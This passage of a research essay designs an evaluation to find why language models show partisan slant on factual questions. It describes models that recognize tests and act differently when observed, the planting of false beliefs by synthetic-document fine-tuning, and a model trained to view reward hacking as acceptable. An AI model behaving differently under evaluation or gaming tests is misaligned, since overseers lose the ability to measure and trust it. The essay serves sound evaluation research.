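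Each contested question also needs a matching non-political question of about the same difficulty. A question about unemployment under Obama might be matched with one about whether average rainfall in Ohio rose over the same years, if rainfall changed about as much, relative to its usual swings, as unemployment did. Answers to the matching questions show how much answers shift for reasons unrelated to politics, such as mistakes about betting odds. Because some models tend to say yes, "yes" should be the Democratic answer on half the contested questions.

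### Six ways of asking

Each reply comes from a fresh conversation, and researchers send every prompt five times.

- *Plain question.* The model gives the probability that unemployment rose under Obama.
- *Accuracy-scored question.* The prompt announces the Brier score. A comparison prompt promises a fixed reward for any answer.
- *Bets.* The model accepts or declines bets at several odds.
- *Changed user.* The user mentions being a Democrat or a Republican.
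- *Changed persona.* The model answers as a Democrat, a Republican or a careful statistician.
- *Data task.* An agent analyzes one set of economic figures, which the researchers attribute to a Democratic president, a Republican president or an unnamed leader.

The bets need a wider range of odds than Smolin and Wilder used, because theirs could not distinguish between credences above 33%. Offering the same four bets on the opposite answer would add cut-offs at 67%, 80%, 90% and 95%, since a bet that awards *r* points if unemployment did not rise is worth taking when the credence that it rose is below *r*/(*r* + 1). A bet at even odds would add one at 50%.

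Without the data task, the evaluation would need 17 prompts for each of 800 questions, or 68,000 replies per model with five repeats. Botas and colleagues collected about 11,000 replies per model, so this would be expensive but possible. Their judges could also score replies written in ordinary prose. When those judges rated the same replies for a claim and for its negation, the two credences summed to within 0.03 of 1 on average.

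### What each explanation predicts

The main measure is a party's *excess*, which is the average probability that a model gives to the party's answers minus the share of those answers that are true.

| Explanation | Plain question | Accuracy scored | Bets | Changed user | Statistician persona | Data with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated belief | No excess | No change | Match the answer | No change | No change | Same conclusion |
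| Sincere but miscalibrated belief | Steady excess for one party | Little change | Same excess | No change | Little change | Leans towards the belief where the data leave room |
| Partisan voice learned from text | Excess, larger with partisan wording | Excess shrinks | Excess shrinks if the wording is plain | Follows the style of the prompt, even if the user supports the other side | Excess mostly disappears | Right figures, perhaps a slanted write-up |
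| Deference to the user | Little excess | Little change | Little excess | Excess reverses with the user's party | Little excess | Same conclusion unless the user takes a side |
| Trained suppression | Evasion or a fixed line on certain topics | Little change | A better figure may appear | Little change | A better figure may appear | Right figures in the working but not in the summary |
| No stable belief | Changes with the wording | Changes in no steady direction | Don't fit the stated probabilities | Changes in no steady direction | Changes in no steady direction | Varies between runs with the same label |

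The table leaves out the Democratic and Republican personas, which serve only to check that the model can produce partisan answers on request.

The rows for suppression and a learned voice are similar, so telling them apart also requires testing the base model. A real model may fit more than one row. For example, it could sincerely overrate one party's claims a little and exaggerate further for users who support that party.

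### Two models with the same slant

Suppose Party A's answers happen to be true on 140 of the later questions and 100 of the older ones, or 240 out of 400 (60%). Two hypothetical models both give Party A's answers an average probability of 0.80, so we could not distinguish them by surveying their stated answers.

| | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of Party A's answers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
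| Share of those answers that are true | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Excess in stated answers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability implied by bets | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Excess in bets | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The share of the excess that disappears when a model has to act is

(stated probability − probability in bets) / (stated probability − share true).

For model one this is (0.80 − 0.79) / (0.80 − 0.60), or 5%. Its slant is mostly sincere error if it also persists under the statistician persona and in a data task that names no president. For model two it is (0.80 − 0.62) / (0.80 − 0.60), or 90%.

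A single bet can show the difference on a typical question. Each model is offered a bet that wins 2 points if Party A's answer is false and loses 1 point if it is true. Model two assigns a probability of 0.38 to winning, which gives an expected gain of 0.14 points, so it accepts. Model one assigns a probability of 0.21, which gives an expected loss of 0.37 points, so it declines.

The 90% doesn't show that model two knew the right answers all along. Its average could fall from 0.80 to 0.62 in at least two ways:

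| | When Party A's answer is true | When it is false | Average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answers | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Bets, if the model knows better | 0.85 | 0.275 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Bets, if the model is only less sure | 0.67 | 0.545 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The Brier scores assume that the model gives the same probability to every question in a column. A model that has the correct information lowers its probability only where Party A is wrong, as Dale would, while a model that is just less sure lowers it on every question. The less sure model's bets are hardly more accurate than its stated answers. It is more like Erin, who took the payment for "don't know".

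The calculation must also correct for changes unrelated to politics. Suppose model two's stated probabilities average 0.80 on a set of non-political partners, but its bets on them imply 0.72. Betting then lowers its probabilities by 0.08 without any partisan motive. That leaves 0.10 of the 0.18 drop on contested questions to explain, which is 50% of the excess rather than 90%.

The percentage is useless when the excess is small. If the bets could be off by 0.03 in either direction, model two's uncorrected figure could be anywhere from 75% to 105%. If the excess were only 0.02, the same error would be larger than the excess itself.

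### Objections to the separate arms

Announcing a score may make a model reason for longer or adopt a different persona. Researchers can use the fixed reward and the statistician persona to detect these effects, and can also limit every arm to the same amount of reasoning.

Bets have a similar weakness, because a model may play the part of a gambler. The remedy is to pose the same choice without a bet, by stating either a minimum probability or penalties for the two kinds of error. When Smolin and Wilder compared the three versions, a formula fitted to two of them predicted the most capable models' choices in the third almost perfectly. If a model's bets on contested facts differ from its choices in the other two versions, the betting language is probably responsible.

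Personality testing offers another control that involves no money. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models fill in questionnaires on behalf of 50 invented people, with instructions either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The answers differed greatly between the two conditions when the models rated statements one at a time, but much less when they had to choose between two equally flattering statements.

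Researchers could use the same method on contested facts by pairing two claims that please the same side, one true and one false, and asking which is more likely to be true. For example, "unemployment rose under Obama" and "the federal debt rose under Obama" both suit a critic of Obama. Dale gets the same pleasure from either, so the term for cheering cancels out and he picks the claim about debt, which is true. If a model chooses correctly between such claims but calls both true when asked about them separately, it has information that its separate answers don't show.

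It is not yet known whether this works for models as it does for people. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared people with eleven language models on a survey design that makes people's answers less guarded, and warns against expecting the same effect in models. Instruction-tuned models tended particularly strongly towards socially approved answers, which is one more reason to test the base model too.

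People may also dispute the reference answers. Reviewers from both parties should agree on the source for each question before anyone sees a model's replies, and the question should specify which release of the figures to use, since agencies revise them. Some distrust of the source will remain, which researchers can measure by asking what the agency reported in half the trials and what really happened in the other half. A model that answers "fell" to the agency question and "rose" to the other is being consistent if it is answering as a Republican who thinks the government rigs its figures.

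### Models that recognize a test

A model may answer contested questions more neutrally if it recognizes them as a test of political bias. The evaluation would then miss the slant that ordinary users see.

Quiz-style questions are easy to recognize. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5 27B to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. With no special instructions, the symbol appeared in these shares of replies:

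| Prompts | Replies with the symbol |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU) | 90.8% |
| Test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 89.4% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 7.7% |
| Simulated office work with a chance to misbehave | 0.0% |

The training examples included benchmark questions, so the top two figures may overstate how often an ordinary model detects a test question. But the original Qwen model's reasoning also identified 34.5% of the MMLU prompts and 43.0% of the TruthfulQA prompts as test questions.

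Models can change their answers when they recognize a test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that models described their personalities as more admirable when they seemed to infer that they were being tested. Asking five questions at once had about as much effect as telling them outright that it was a test. The size and direction of the change are hard to predict. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken test awareness, and the effect on behavior differed from model to model.

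An obvious control is to discard every run in which the model mentions a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this in an experiment on whether models admit to following hints about users' preferences. For 11 of 15 models, a judge flagged such mentions in fewer than 5% of runs in every condition, and excluding the flagged runs did not eliminate the main result.

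That control is useful, but it catches only the models that mention the test. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time, yet unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code differently under evaluation. After they removed every detected mention of evaluation from the reasoning, one model's behavior still differed by 7 percentage points between test and ordinary prompts, and a smaller model's by 65.

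Reading a model's internal activity doesn't yet solve the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probes on the best layer of each of six open models could distinguish honesty-test prompts from real users' prompts. The models almost never mentioned a test when answering the honesty prompts. But a probe that separates two sets of prompts may be detecting their style, and it doesn't necessarily show whether the model recognized a particular prompt as a test. When Donnelly and colleagues used their symbol to check that, neither probes nor two newer methods of reading internal activity were reliable.

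The better control is to vary how much the question looks like a test. Researchers should ask one question per conversation and embed half of the questions in ordinary work, such as checking a paragraph for a local newsletter. They can also tell the model, truthfully or not, that it is facing a test or a real user. If the excess for Party A is 0.05 in quiz form and 0.20 in the newsletter, the quiz result does not reliably show what users see. If the two are equal, recognizing a test probably has little effect on the model's answers, even if the model does so often.

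### Trying it first on models with known beliefs

Before anyone applies the evaluation to a commercial model, it should correctly classify some models whose beliefs the researchers chose. Censored Chinese models are an existing example of suppression. Researchers can create an example of sincere error by implanting a false belief in a model.

The usual method is *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and posts that treat a false claim as true, and researchers then train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims this way, usually one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Each time, they mixed 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried a highly persuasive system prompt and direct edits to the parts of the model that store a fact.

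One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests covered three aspects of belief:

| Aspect | Examples of tests | Persuasive prompt | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Write code for a smart oven; estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Mostly used the false claim | Mostly used the false claim |
| Robustness | Hear that the claim may be false; find the error in a text; debate another model for four turns | Often gave the claim up | Mostly kept it |
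| Internal activity | Apply a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements | Mostly read as true | Mostly read as true |

Direct edits did badly throughout. Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. One model used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

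Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model that held 20 implanted falsehoods and 20 implanted truths. The probe identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These plausible claims were the hardest to distinguish from real knowledge.

The six arms could mistake a model that is only following a prompt for a sincere believer. In the results, such a model used the false claim in practical tasks and the ordinary probe failed to tell it apart from a believer, so it could pass as sincere in both the bets and the data task. It did respond differently from a believer when challenged. The evaluation should therefore add a challenge, such as telling the model that part of what it learned was false and asking what it really thinks. It should challenge true answers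 just as often, because a deferential model will abandon those too.

When Slocum and colleagues made a trained Qwen3 32B model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text), it kept its implanted beliefs. This suggests that more reasoning alone does not necessarily correct a sincere error, which bears on the worry about the accuracy-scored arm.

To try the evaluation on contested facts, researchers could train several copies of one model on an obscure statistic, such as the number of rural post offices under a particular governor. A fact as well documented as unemployment under Obama would be much harder to reverse. They would train one copy on the wrong figure everywhere, in official tables as well as partisan posts. They would train a second on the right figure in the tables and the wrong one in the posts, and also train it to chat in the style of the posts. They would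 reward a third for agreeing with users on other subjects. A separate team, not told which copy was which, would then run the evaluation and try to identify the cause of each slant.

Training a new copy for every false fact is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single Qwen3 8B model to adopt whatever claim appears in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about new false claims, it answered as if they were true, without citing the prompt, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. It abandoned the claims more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about one claim, so it is a less certain example of sincere error. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised some scores but made them harder to trust, because the training targeted what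 the test measures. Developers who trained a model on this evaluation would create the same problem.

Even a model that passes every belief test may not hold the belief as researchers intended. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents arguing that exploiting flaws in coding tests is acceptable because it helps developers find them. The model endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. If it had held the view deeply, learning to exploit such flaws should not have made it behave badly in other ways. A prompt with the same message did prevent that effect. But after the models learned to cheat, those trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale of misbehavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen neither the documents nor the prompt.

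Implanting a plain statistic could have a different result, because the implanted view was partly a judgment about what is acceptable, and the documents may have strengthened a link between cheating and bad behavior. Even so, researchers in the post office trial should not assume that the copy trained on the wrong figure everywhere believes it. If the evaluation indicates that it doesn't, the training may be at fault, and researchers should test several copies and several statistics before blaming the evaluation.
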